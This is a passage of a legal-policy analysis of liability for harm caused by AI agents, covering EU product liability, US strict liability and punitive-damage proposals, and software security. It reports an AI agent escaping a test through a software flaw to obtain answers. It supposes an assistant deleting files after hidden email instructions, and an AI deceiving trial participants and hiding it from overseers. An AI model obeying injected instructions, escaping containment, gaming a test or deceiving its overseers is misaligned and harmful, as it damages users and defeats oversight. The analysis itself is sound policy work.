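The directive covers only damage suffered by individuals, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive also forbids limits on a company's total liability. The 1985 law had allowed such limits for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, and Germany set its limit at €85 million.

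The directive has large exclusions. It does not cover property that the victim uses only for work, or data that the victim uses for work even part of the time. It also excludes purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses them money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out.

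This leaves out much of the harm in cybersecurity. A family whose photographs an agent deletes can claim compensation, but a hospital that loses its patient records cannot, and Hugging Face could not use the directive at all. If an agent leaks patient records instead of deleting them, the patients have to rely on data protection law.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The victim still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The directive's test for a defect resembles the American consumer expectations test, but it lets courts consider whether the product can learn new behaviour and whether it meets security requirements. The recitals add that a manufacturer remains liable when it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. This counters the defence that the company could not have predicted the behaviour more firmly than California's AB 316 does.

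Once victims present enough evidence to make a claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. American plaintiffs already have broad discovery, but many European courts have traditionally offered much less. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the new duty goes beyond the country's existing rules, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The law firm warns that companies may have to disclose messages to their in-house lawyers, which many member states do not treat as privileged.

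Courts must also make certain presumptions in the victim's favour.

| What has to be established | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
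| The product was defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of damage | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The rule on obvious malfunctions (the recitals' example is an exploding glass bottle) is close to Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. But Ramakrishnan would usually let a jury decide whether to infer a breach, whereas a European court must presume the defect unless the company disproves it.

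The last presumption in the table will probably matter most for AI. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of complexity, and victims can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the system works.

Companies can object that presumptions make them pay for harm they did not cause, but requiring near certainty can lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose a maker faces 100 similar claims, each with a 60% chance that a defect caused the loss. If the court presumes causation every time and the maker cannot rebut it, the maker pays for about 40 losses that had other causes. A court that required near certainty would award nothing, even for the 60 or so losses that the defect caused. The maker can reduce the errors under the presumption by keeping records that show which claims are false.

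The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the company has, though, so a company that never logged what its agent did has little to disclose. The recitals partly address this by presuming that a product is defective if it lacks logging that the law requires, but this presumption doesn't apply where no law requires logs.

### A claim over deleted photographs

Suppose Lena, who lives in Munich, buys an AI assistant in 2027 to organise the files on her home computer. An attacker sends her an email containing hidden instructions. The assistant follows them and deletes fifteen years of family photographs. Lena has no backup and pays a recovery firm €1,800 to restore most of them. The maker says its model is too complex for anyone to explain why it followed the instructions.

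The €1,800 counts as damage. If Lena could have downloaded the photographs again for free, she would have no material loss. If the folder had also held invoices for her translation business, she could not claim for those. Whether she gets anything for the distress of losing the rest of the photographs would depend on German law.

She shows the court the email, the assistant's activity history and a researcher's article describing the same weakness. This evidence should make her claim plausible, so the judge orders the maker to disclose its security tests and its records of earlier attacks. The maker objects that these contain trade secrets. That does not automatically excuse it from disclosing them, but the judge can limit who sees them. If the maker hands over millions of lines of raw logs, the judge can order it to present them in an understandable form.

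If the maker refuses to disclose the evidence, the court now presumes a defect. If the maker discloses everything and nobody can explain the model even then, Lena can cite the maker's own argument about complexity and say that proof is excessively difficult, and therefore that she has to show only that a defect is likely. She has a good case, since people are entitled to expect that a stranger's email cannot make an assistant delete their files. The activity history shows the assistant opening the email and then deleting the photographs, which should be enough to establish the causal link.

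Her case might be easier to prove if the assistant did not meet a mandatory security rule. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, will supply many such rules, but its main requirements do not apply until December 2027.

Under the directive, the maker would not be less liable because an attacker exploited a security hole in its defective product. Nor could it avoid liability by showing that the hole appeared only after Lena bought the assistant, if it still controls the software and the defect lies in an update or in the lack of one needed for safety. The directive does not require companies to issue updates, but it makes them liable for harm that results from a missing security update. If the maker had sent Lena a fix and she had carelessly ignored it, the court could reduce or refuse her damages. A disclaimer in the terms of use would not limit the maker's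 liability.

The maker's best hope is the development risk defence, which protects a company if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Courts consider the most advanced knowledge accessible at any point while the maker controlled the product, not just what the company knew. Researchers have written about hidden instructions in emails for years, so the defence should fail here. It is much stronger for a frontier model that deceives its user in a way nobody has seen before. The field knows that models sometimes deceive people, but it may have been impossible to find this particular failure by testing. Courts will have to decide whether knowledge of the general risk is enough to defeat the defence, and their answer could determine how much the directive does about the newest risks.

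Lena might still not bother to sue over €1,800. But if the same attack cost 20,000 customers that much each, their losses would total €36 million. EU law lets qualified consumer organisations combine such claims in a group action. Without group actions, easier proof may not change what the maker spends on security.

### How far member states have got

In August 2026, less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three member states that had finished writing the directive into national law: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft legislation, seven had taken only first steps, and the firm found no progress in five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain). Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8. Austria finished consulting on a draft in November, but as of December 4 its government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky.

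A state's delay hurts victims because, as a rule, nobody can enforce a directive against a private company until the state has written it into national law. If a state misses the deadline, its judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a victim may be able to sue the state, but neither is a good substitute for a claim against the maker.

National laws will also differ. Finland excludes the development risk defence, which the directive allows within limits, so a maker that would escape liability in Germany for an undiscoverable defect might have to pay in Finland. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make it easier for victims to show that proof is too difficult. The directive doesn't expressly allow states to change the threshold for the presumption, and the Court of Justice may have to rule on whether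 they can.

### The AI Liability Directive

Victims whose losses fall outside the product rules still have to prove fault under national law. The European Commission proposed a second directive to help them, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). It would have changed only how victims prove their claims, leaving each country's rules on fault and damage in place.

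Suppose a recruitment firm's AI tool rejects a qualified applicant, who suspects that the firm ignored instructions to have a person check every rejection. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the firm to disclose its records. If the firm refused, the court would have presumed that the firm had breached its duty of care. Once the applicant had established the breach, the court could also have presumed that the breach led to the rejection, if this was reasonably likely. The applicant would still have had to show that the rejection caused a loss, and the firm could have rebutted both presumptions.

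Businesses could have used these rules too, which would have filled one of the largest gaps in the Product Liability Directive. But the disclosure rule covered only systems classed as high-risk under the EU's 2024 AI Act. These include AI for recruitment and credit scoring, but usually not a general office agent. A company hacked by such an agent would therefore have had to find proof of carelessness without the proposal's help. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption of causation would have applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

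The proposal also did not change which losses each country's law compensates. French law generally allows claims for purely financial loss caused by fault, while German negligence law mostly does not. A shop that lost a week's sales to a hacking AI agent might therefore recover the money in Lyon but not in Munich.

The Commission announced the withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, saying it foresaw no agreement on the proposal. Stanciuc connects the decision to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

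In July 2025 the law professor Andrea Bertolini instead recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. A single operator would be liable to the victim, who would not have to prove fault or a defect. He favoured this approach partly to prevent member states from each writing their own rules. But his proposal also relies on the high-risk category, so it would not necessarily cover an agent that breaks into computers unless lawmakers defined the category by what a system can do as well as by what people use it for.

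### The argument in October 2026

The break-ins by AI agents revived the dispute. On October 22 the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over liability in the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. She compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, saying that people call such a charger "cheap, dangerous junk" and expect the manufacturer to pay.

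On the other side, the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari said the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, parts of which are not yet in force. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also says the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). The division does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German from the centre-right, is among the members who see gaps in the law.

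Kokalari's side has a reasonable case that it is too early for a further law. The Commission gained its powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models only on August 2, 2026, and no court has yet applied the new product rules. The product rules already impose costs, and Januschewsky, who is about to release an app, thinks they matter more than the AI Act to small businesses that build software. A further law would add to these businesses' legal bills before anyone knows how well the existing rules work.

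The claim that the AI Act makes liability unnecessary is weaker. The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines could deter developers at least as well as damages would. But victims don't receive the money, and a developer that follows the rules owes no fine, no matter how much harm its model causes.

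The Product Liability Directive also does little about dangerous testing. It covers an unsold product only once someone puts it to commercial use in the EU. If a developer tests an agent on servers in California and the agent escapes and wipes a family's computer in Paris, the developer can argue that the directive does not apply. Bringing back the 2022 proposal would not fully solve this, because the family would still have to prove fault. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. A European law limited to such attacks could cover testing and let businesses claim compensation, while costing ordinary software makers less than a general AI liability act.

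## Make frontier developers strictly liable, with extra damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil thinks making negligence or defects easier to prove would still give frontier developers too little reason to be careful. He wants them to pay for the harm their models cause even if no one was careless. He also wants courts to add punitive damages when a small accident shows that the same model could have caused a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

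### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil starts from the claim that building frontier models is dangerous even when companies do it carefully. He compares it with blasting rock or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so he would apply the same rule to their developers.

He also argues that courts in negligence cases don't consider many of the decisions that create the danger, just as they don't consider whether a driver's trip was worth the risk. He expects courts to check whether a developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built that kind of model. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he told Filan that no court is likely to fault a company for building a general language model when it could have built a system limited to science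 and engineering.

Ramakrishnan disputes this. He cites cases in which courts did fault the decision to sell a product, and he argues that the line between doing something too much and doing it carelessly is mostly a matter of description. Releasing an unpredictable model could be called either, but "careless" sounds more natural. Judges don't let juries decide whether a driver should have made a trip, because everyone accepts that people drive. The release of a model that may turn dangerous isn't customarily accepted, and under the usual instructions, jurors decide what a reasonably careful person would have done.

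He is probably right about reckless releases, but Weil's argument still holds for releases that look reasonable by industry standards. Weil wants a developer that sees a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction to wait six months for better tools. A jury is unlikely to find a company careless for not waiting if none of its competitors waited either.

Weil's last premise is the judgment-proof problem. He told Filan that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, which would cover about a thousand deaths at the $10 million per life that US regulators typically use. Ramakrishnan considers the problem a reason to prefer negligence, while Weil wants to charge developers for the risk before the disaster happens because of it.

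### Whether a court would call it abnormally dangerous

A judge, not a jury, decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. Judges usually rely on one of the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of judge-made law. The Second Restatement, from 1977, lists six factors for the judge to weigh together. Maine's highest court adopted it in a 2009 blasting case, *Dyer v. Maine Drilling* (available in Open Casebook). The factors apply roughly as follows to a frontier model that can hack on its own.

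| Factor | How it applies |
|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Helps the victim if the judge looks at hacking, less so if the judge looks at everything the model does |
| Harm likely to be great | Helps the victim if experts show that the model could shut down hospitals or power grids |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Helps the victim, because developers themselves describe safety as unsolved |
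| Activity is uncommon | Disputed |
| Activity does not suit the place | Mostly irrelevant, though testing on a network linked to the internet is a bit like blasting in a city |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Helps the developer |

The Third Restatement has a shorter test, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's course materials. The activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. This test dropped value to the community as a factor (Simmons 2009), but it made common usage an absolute bar to strict liability. A developer would therefore want to argue value to the community under the older test and common usage under the newer one.

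Whether an activity is in common usage depends largely on how the judge describes it. Weil says that training frontier models is clearly uncommon, because few companies can afford the computing power. The developer will say that its activity is providing AI services, which people use all day long. The Institute's commentary partly supports the developer, since it treats electricity lines and gas mains as common even though a single company may run them. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous capabilities will be harder to call uncommon as more developers acquire them. A victim would do best with a narrow description, such as testing autonomous hacking agents with their safeguards off. Shavell rejects the requirement that the activity be uncommon, because it excludes every common activity from strict liability, however dangerous.

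The factor on reasonable care is also less favourable to victims than it looks. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a tank car in a rail yard near Chicago. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to hold the shipper strictly liable, because careful maintenance would have prevented the leak and negligence law could deal with careless maintenance. A victim who clearly shows which mistake let an AI agent escape therefore makes her case look more like ordinary negligence, which weakens her argument for strict liability.

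Courts have also generally refused to apply the doctrine to companies that sell dangerous products. Ramakrishnan cites a 1985 Oregon case about a gun maker, in which the court required the danger to be inherent in the activity rather than result from misuse. The doctrine therefore fits cases where a developer loses control of its own agents much better than cases where a customer uses its model to commit a crime.

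Weil thinks courts could call frontier development abnormally dangerous without departing far from existing law, but he doesn't expect them to. Even if they did, the Third Restatement's rule would cover only physical harm. A company like Hugging Face, whose known losses were not physical, would probably recover nothing under it.

### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Weil illustrates his proposal for punitive damages with an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. The drug makes participants very ill, and they sue. Weil considers this a near miss because the system's only goal was to finish one trial, but the people who deployed it had no good reason to be sure that its deception would serve such a limited goal.

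Suppose 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000. The jury would have to judge the risk as the company should have seen it at the time, since everyone now knows that the catastrophe did not happen.

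With this calculation, the company bears the whole risk only if every such deployment leads to a lawsuit. If one in ten does, the company expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be $20 billion to cover the full risk. In general, the award should equal the expected uninsurable harm per year divided by the number of near misses per year that reach a court.

Suppose a developer's models have a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm, which is $1 billion a year in expected harm. If a near miss leads to a judgment only once a century, each award has to be $100 billion for damages to average $1 billion a year. If the developer's expert convinces the jury that the chance was one in a million, the expected harm falls to $10 million a year and the award falls to $1 billion.

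Serious people disagree about AI risk by at least that much. Weil replies that the jury will know how the model failed, which gives it more information than a regulator could have had before release. Weil also argues that every safety policy, including doing nothing, depends on some estimate of the risk, and that juries can be very inaccurate as long as they don't lean one way, because companies respond to the average payment they expect.

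The last reply works only if the company can pay the full award. If half of all juries choose $1 billion and the other half choose $100 billion, the average award is $50.5 billion. But a company worth $50 billion can't pay more than that, so its average payment is only $25.5 billion, and the overestimates no longer make up for the underestimates. A $100 billion award would also bankrupt the company over an accident that may have hurt only a few people, so the judgment-proof problem returns at a smaller scale.

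The size of each award depends on the number of near misses per catastrophe. The example assumes a hundred, so the award for each near miss is a hundredth of the catastrophe's cost. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil calculates that with a thousand near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harm up to a thousand times the largest insurable loss. That would be $10 trillion if the largest insurable loss is $10 billion, the limit he mentioned to Filan. He accepts that with only ten near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages could not cover the most extreme risks.

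The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested limiting juries' discretion with a formula that would multiply damages according to how many items on a checklist of danger signs an accident showed. Weil told Filan that the formula looked fairly arbitrary and that many of the items were not yes-or-no questions. He would accept a fixed formula in a statute if someone devised one with quantities that juries could estimate. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024) discusses putting part of the damages into an AI safety fund so that a few plaintiffs don't receive all the money.

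### Precautions that remove only the warnings

Punitive damages for near misses give a company a reason to prevent near misses, but preventing them may do nothing to prevent catastrophes. Suppose the developer in the invented example can buy two precautions. A filter that catches clumsy scams by the developer's agents costs $50 million a year and halves the number of near misses, but doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe. Better containment costs $300 million a year and halves both the number of near misses and the risk of catastrophe. If courts award $100 billion per near miss, the yearly figures are as follows:

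| What the company buys | Precautions | Expected punitive damages | Company's total | Expected catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Filter | $50 million | $500 million | $550 million | $1 billion |
| Containment | $300 million | $500 million | $800 million | $500 million |
| Both | $350 million | $250 million | $600 million | $500 million |

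The company buys only the filter, which cuts its legal costs nearly in half. Everyone else faces the same danger as before, with fewer warnings.

To address this problem, Weil's formula includes a second quantity besides the size of the risk. The court would ask how much a company's precautions against harms it could pay for would also reduce the uninsurable risk. The award should be high if the natural response to an accident is better containment, but low if it is a filter, because a high award would then mostly lead companies to add filters.

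A low award keeps the company from wasting money on filters, but it also gives the company no reason to pay for containment. A court could instead raise the award as near misses become rarer. If the filter cut them to one every two centuries, the award for each would be $200 billion. The company's expected payments would return to $1 billion a year, so the filter would save it nothing. This solves the problem in theory, but the jury would have to estimate how many accidents the filter had prevented, and hardly any company could pay $200 billion.

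### The Future of Life Institute's bill

A legislature can impose strict liability by statute without resolving the argument over the Restatements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for the states, declares frontier development abnormally dangerous and makes developers strictly liable when a frontier model causes catastrophic harm. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026), argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories.

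The bill covers companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations and that develop or control a frontier model. Victims could collect the full amount from any such developer that contributed to the model, and that developer could then recover shares from the others. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill exempts independent deployers and users from this form of liability, and it voids contracts that would make them reimburse the developer.

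The Institute's bill has no damages for near misses. The developer pays only after a catastrophe, when it is least likely to have enough money. Weil criticised Anthropic for this in 2024, when the company asked California lawmakers to focus on holding developers responsible for actual catastrophes. The bill is tougher than Anthropic wanted, since following best practice would be no defence. But it would work best on disasters that cost more than $1 billion and less than the developer is worth. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly fall below its thresholds.

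The bill may also reach further than intended. The 100 deaths can come from separate events over twelve months, across all of one developer's models. A chatbot that gives medical advice to an enormous number of people could plausibly pass that total through separate, reasonable mistakes, and the developer would then owe damages for all of the deaths even if the chatbot had saved thousands of lives. A bereaved family would also have to show that 99 other people had died. Counting only deaths with a common cause, such as one attack or one malfunction, would solve both problems.

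### Rhode Island's bill

Rhode Island's legislature has considered a different kind of strict liability, which depends on what the model did and not on how much harm followed. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) explains the Senate version, SB 358, which Weil helped design. For example, a user might tell an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent might then send phishing emails and steal people's identities as the easiest way to do this, and hide it well enough that a careful user would not notice. Under current law, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under SB 358, they would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the agent intended or could have foreseen it.

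The House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), applied only to very large models and protected only people who were not using them. Its successor, *H 8052* (2026), dropped both limits.

| | Weil's proposal | Institute's bill | Rhode Island's H 8052 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes the developer liable | Harm from the model's inherent dangers | Catastrophic harm | Conduct that would be a tort or crime if a person did it |
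| Which developers | Those training or deploying abnormally dangerous systems | A few very large ones | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes an AI system |
| Does the developer's own care protect it? | No | No | No |
| Extra damages for near misses | Yes | No | No |

H 8052 is close to vicarious liability, and it addresses the objection that an AI cannot commit a tort. If a person who did the same thing would have acted intentionally, the court presumes that the AI system did too, and the developer cannot argue in its defense that AI systems have no mental states. An AI system that broke into a company's servers would easily meet this test.

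The bill excludes conduct that resulted from the user's negligence. This exclusion poorly fits a case like OpenAI's, where the developer was also the user, because OpenAI could avoid strict liability by arguing that it had been negligent. It would be reluctant to argue this, but it might do so if the victim's losses were purely financial and a negligence claim would fail anyway.

The bill's defences are more worrying. A developer escapes liability if its system met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. The 2025 version made this a defence only to strict liability, but H 8052 makes it an absolute defence to all liability, "including liability under the common law". In Ramakrishnan's poisonous mushroom example, the chatbot did no worse than a careful human adviser, so the careless developer could defeat the user's negligence claim, and the user would be worse off than with no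 bill. Restoring the 2025 wording would fix the problem.

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, opposes the bill. Gilrein (2026), writing for the group, argues that holding companies liable regardless of how careful they are removes their incentive to invest in safety. That is wrong wherever the investment prevents accidents, because a company with fewer accidents pays less in damages. He has a much stronger objection to the bill's definition of a developer, which covers anyone who fine-tunes a model and releases it for free, even if a stranger then uses it in a way the developer never knew about. He also points out that nobody has settled which human standard of care applies to a system that performs many different kinds of tasks.

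A Senate committee held the 2025 bill for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). FastDemocracy's *HB 8052* (2026) lists the newer bill's last action as its referral to the House Judiciary Committee in February 2026.

### Tools that help defenders too

The objection that strict liability discourages useful products applies to hacking as well as to medical advice. A model that finds flaws in software helps people repair them as well as exploit them. Suppose publishing such a model would prevent $300 million in harm, enable $100 million in harm, and earn its developer $50 million. Society would be better off if the developer published it, but under strict liability the developer would lose $50 million.

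Ramakrishnan accepts that the law could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, but he doubts that anyone can define them. Attacking a power grid without human help presumably counts. Finding flaws in complicated code might count, and finding them in simple code probably shouldn't. The only sensible test is how much risk each capability adds and what justifies that risk, which courts already consider in negligence cases. He also notes that liability has probably driven valuable vaccines off the market.

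Weil replies that developers should be exempt from paying for harm only if liability would destroy more benefit than the harm it prevents and there is no better way to reward that benefit. For security tools there may well be a better way, because companies already pay outsiders for each flaw they report. Paying a developer for flaws its model helped fix is much easier than paying it for overdoses its chatbot helped prevent. The objection is also weaker against near-miss damages than against strict liability in general, because an ordinary wrong answer about medicine isn't evidence of catastrophic risk and so would carry no extra damages.

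### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. Weil's proposal would drop that requirement. State legislatures can make this change, but they must still comply with the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which the US Supreme Court reads as forbidding grossly excessive awards.

In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor sued BMW for selling him a repainted car as new. The jury put his loss at $4,000 and awarded $4 million in punitive damages, which the state's highest court cut to $2 million. The U.S. Supreme Court held that $2 million was still too much. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the harm, and the civil penalties for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer that had caused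 $1 million in harm, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. The ratio in Weil's clinical trial is 200 to 1.

One precedent supports Weil. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions if it had worked. Judges may therefore count harm that never happened. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that the potential harm must be harm to the plaintiff, and that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all the victims of a $1 trillion catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit. This is a bigger obstacle for Weil than the ratio, because the whole purpose of his award is to charge developers for harm to everyone else.

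Weil told Filan that a statute announcing the damages in advance might satisfy the Court's concern that companies should know what penalties they face. It would help, and it would give judges a legislated penalty to compare the award with, but it would not clearly overcome *Philip Morris*. A legislature might do better to let the state collect the charge as a civil penalty for creating the risk. The constitutional ban on excessive fines would then apply, but the state would be acting for everyone the model had endangered.

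Weil does not expect judges to make these changes on their own. Judges have mostly ignored economists' older argument for using punitive damages to make up for victims who never sue.

### Catastrophes that come without a warning

Weil's proposal depends on dangerous systems sometimes failing in small ways first. He expects some to have narrow goals, like the one that ran the clinical trial, and others to try something ambitious before they are capable enough to succeed. Filan worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do terrible things and get away with them. Weil answered that even if one system gave no warning, a slightly different one might, and the developer cannot know in advance which it has built. He also pointed out that the near misses don't have to happen, as long as developers expect that they probably will.

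If California's allegations against OpenAI are true, small failures are fairly common, at least for now. But a loss of control leads to punitive damages only if it injures someone who then sues, and Hugging Face has not sued. Weil's rule would give victims more reason to sue, because even a victim with modest losses could win a very large award.

If Hugging Face sued under such a rule, the jury would have to estimate, from what OpenAI should have known in July 2026, how likely agents like these were to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI would argue that the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test. Hugging Face would argue that OpenAI could not have been sure of that when it switched the safeguards off. If the jury put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at one in 100,000, the expected harm would be $10 million, and at one in 1,000 it would be $1 billion.

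Weil accepts that his proposal would do little about risks that may never cause an accident for which damages can be paid. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) adds that developers could move to countries with weaker rules, and that the threat of damages hardly influences governments, which would matter if a state took over the leading companies. He would also require developers to carry insurance, partly because an insurer may worry about a risk that a confident developer dismisses. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve powerful models before release, as they do new drugs.

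## Make software makers and operators pay for weak security

An AI agent that breaks into a computer usually gets in through a security weakness. In *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity?* (Tews, 2026), the policy consultant Evan Swarztrauber says that OpenAI's agents escaped their test through a previously unknown software flaw. Making OpenAI pay for the break-in would give the flawed software's maker no reason to improve it. Several proposals would therefore put part of the loss on software makers and on organisations that run their software without protecting it properly.

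### Why insecure code costs its makers so little

Software makers can be held liable when bad code injures someone. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, cites lawsuits that courts allowed over a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and a truck that stalled in an intersection because of a faulty chip. But most software can't hurt anyone physically, and Musser finds that makers face essentially no liability for ransomware, lost business or the cost of cleaning up after a data breach.

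One reason is that almost every software licence disclaims responsibility for defects or limits what the customer can recover, and courts routinely enforce these terms even when the customer could only accept them or go without the product.

The economic loss rule blocks most of the remaining claims, whether customers or strangers bring them, but it is stricter in some states than in others. After hackers stole card data from the retailer Target, a federal court in Minnesota examined the rule in eleven states and found that it did not clearly bar the customers' claims in six of them.

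The maker can also blame the attacker. Courts are reluctant to make a company pay for someone else's crime, and in 1988 a New York court refused to hold Johnson & Johnson liable for Tylenol capsules poisoned by a criminal. Landlords are an exception. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a federal appeals court in Washington held a landlord liable for an intruder's attack on a tenant. The landlord had stopped employing a doorman despite a series of assaults in the building. A software maker is in some ways like that landlord, since only the maker can repair the code. But the landlord knew about particular crimes in its own hallways, while a maker may know only that criminals attack software in general.

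### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

The largest recent test of these rules is Delta Air Lines' case against the security company CrowdStrike. No attacker was involved, so the case depends on the contract and the economic loss rule. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled more than eight million Windows computers. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights, reset 40,000 servers by hand and estimated its losses at more than $500 million. It alleges that CrowdStrike barely tested the update, sent it to everyone at once and installed it on Delta's machines even though Delta had opted out of automatic updates.

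On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of a state trial court in Atlanta ruled on CrowdStrike's request to dismiss Delta's suit. She rejected Delta's general arguments against applying the economic loss rule. She wrote that both companies were "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have agreed to avoid the rule, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. She also dismissed much of the fraud claim. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

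Two claims survived because they do not depend only on the ordinary duty to take care. The first is computer trespass, which is a wrong under a Georgia statute. Ellerbe found that Delta had alleged enough to suggest that CrowdStrike knowingly entered Delta's computers without permission. The second is gross negligence, meaning carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. CrowdStrike told FOX 5 Atlanta (*Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*) that this claim survived because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship", which courts rarely recognise between companies doing ordinary business. A customer without such a relationship, or without a record of refusing the update, might have lost both claims.

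Delta may still recover very little. Its contract limits CrowdStrike's liability and excludes indirect losses, and CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any award to be in the single-digit millions. An award of $5 million would cover 1% of what Delta says it lost. Georgia courts generally refuse to enforce such limits in cases of gross negligence, so the amount may depend on whether a jury finds CrowdStrike grossly negligent. Delta has some good evidence, including a statement by CrowdStrike's president that the company did something "horribly wrong".

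The suit then moved to discovery, and CrowdStrike still lists it in a later financial filing, *Commitments and Contingencies*. No court appears to have decided yet whether CrowdStrike has to pay. According to CrowdStrike, a federal court dismissed a class action by airline passengers because the law that deregulated the airlines preempts state claims about airline services, even claims against an airline's supplier.

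Customers haven't punished CrowdStrike much either. It went on beating its quarterly forecasts, and Delta was still using the product when Ellerbe ruled.

### Dempsey's minimum standard

Jim Dempsey, who teaches law at Berkeley, thinks every legal theory for suing software makers leads to the question of how buggy is too buggy. He argues in *Standards for Software Liability* that existing security frameworks can't answer it because they describe how to develop software, and a company can follow all the recommended steps and still sell an insecure product. He would start with requirements for the product itself, as a building code specifies the wiring a house must have.

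His proposal sorts flaws into three groups. The maker would be automatically liable for well-known, easily avoided flaws, such as a default password that is the same on every device. For flaws that are hard to detect, the maker would have a safe harbour (protection from liability) if it had followed a secure development process. For flaws in between, courts would decide whether the product was defective. The maker would owe nothing unless someone exploited the flaw and caused damage.

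The automatic rule is hard to write. Dempsey would draw it partly from published lists of dangerous weaknesses. Resilient Cyber's *Software: Liability, Safe Harbor and National Security* reports this proposal and an objection from Jeff Williams, a veteran of software security, who says every type on those lists ranges "from completely obvious to insanely complex". One listed weakness lets an attacker reach private files by typing a file path that the program should have refused. A student could spot it in a small program, but in a large one it may arise only when several components interact. Williams's objection is a good reason to keep the automatic list very short. Default passwords belong on it because nobody has to search for them.

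### Sharma and Zipursky's defect model

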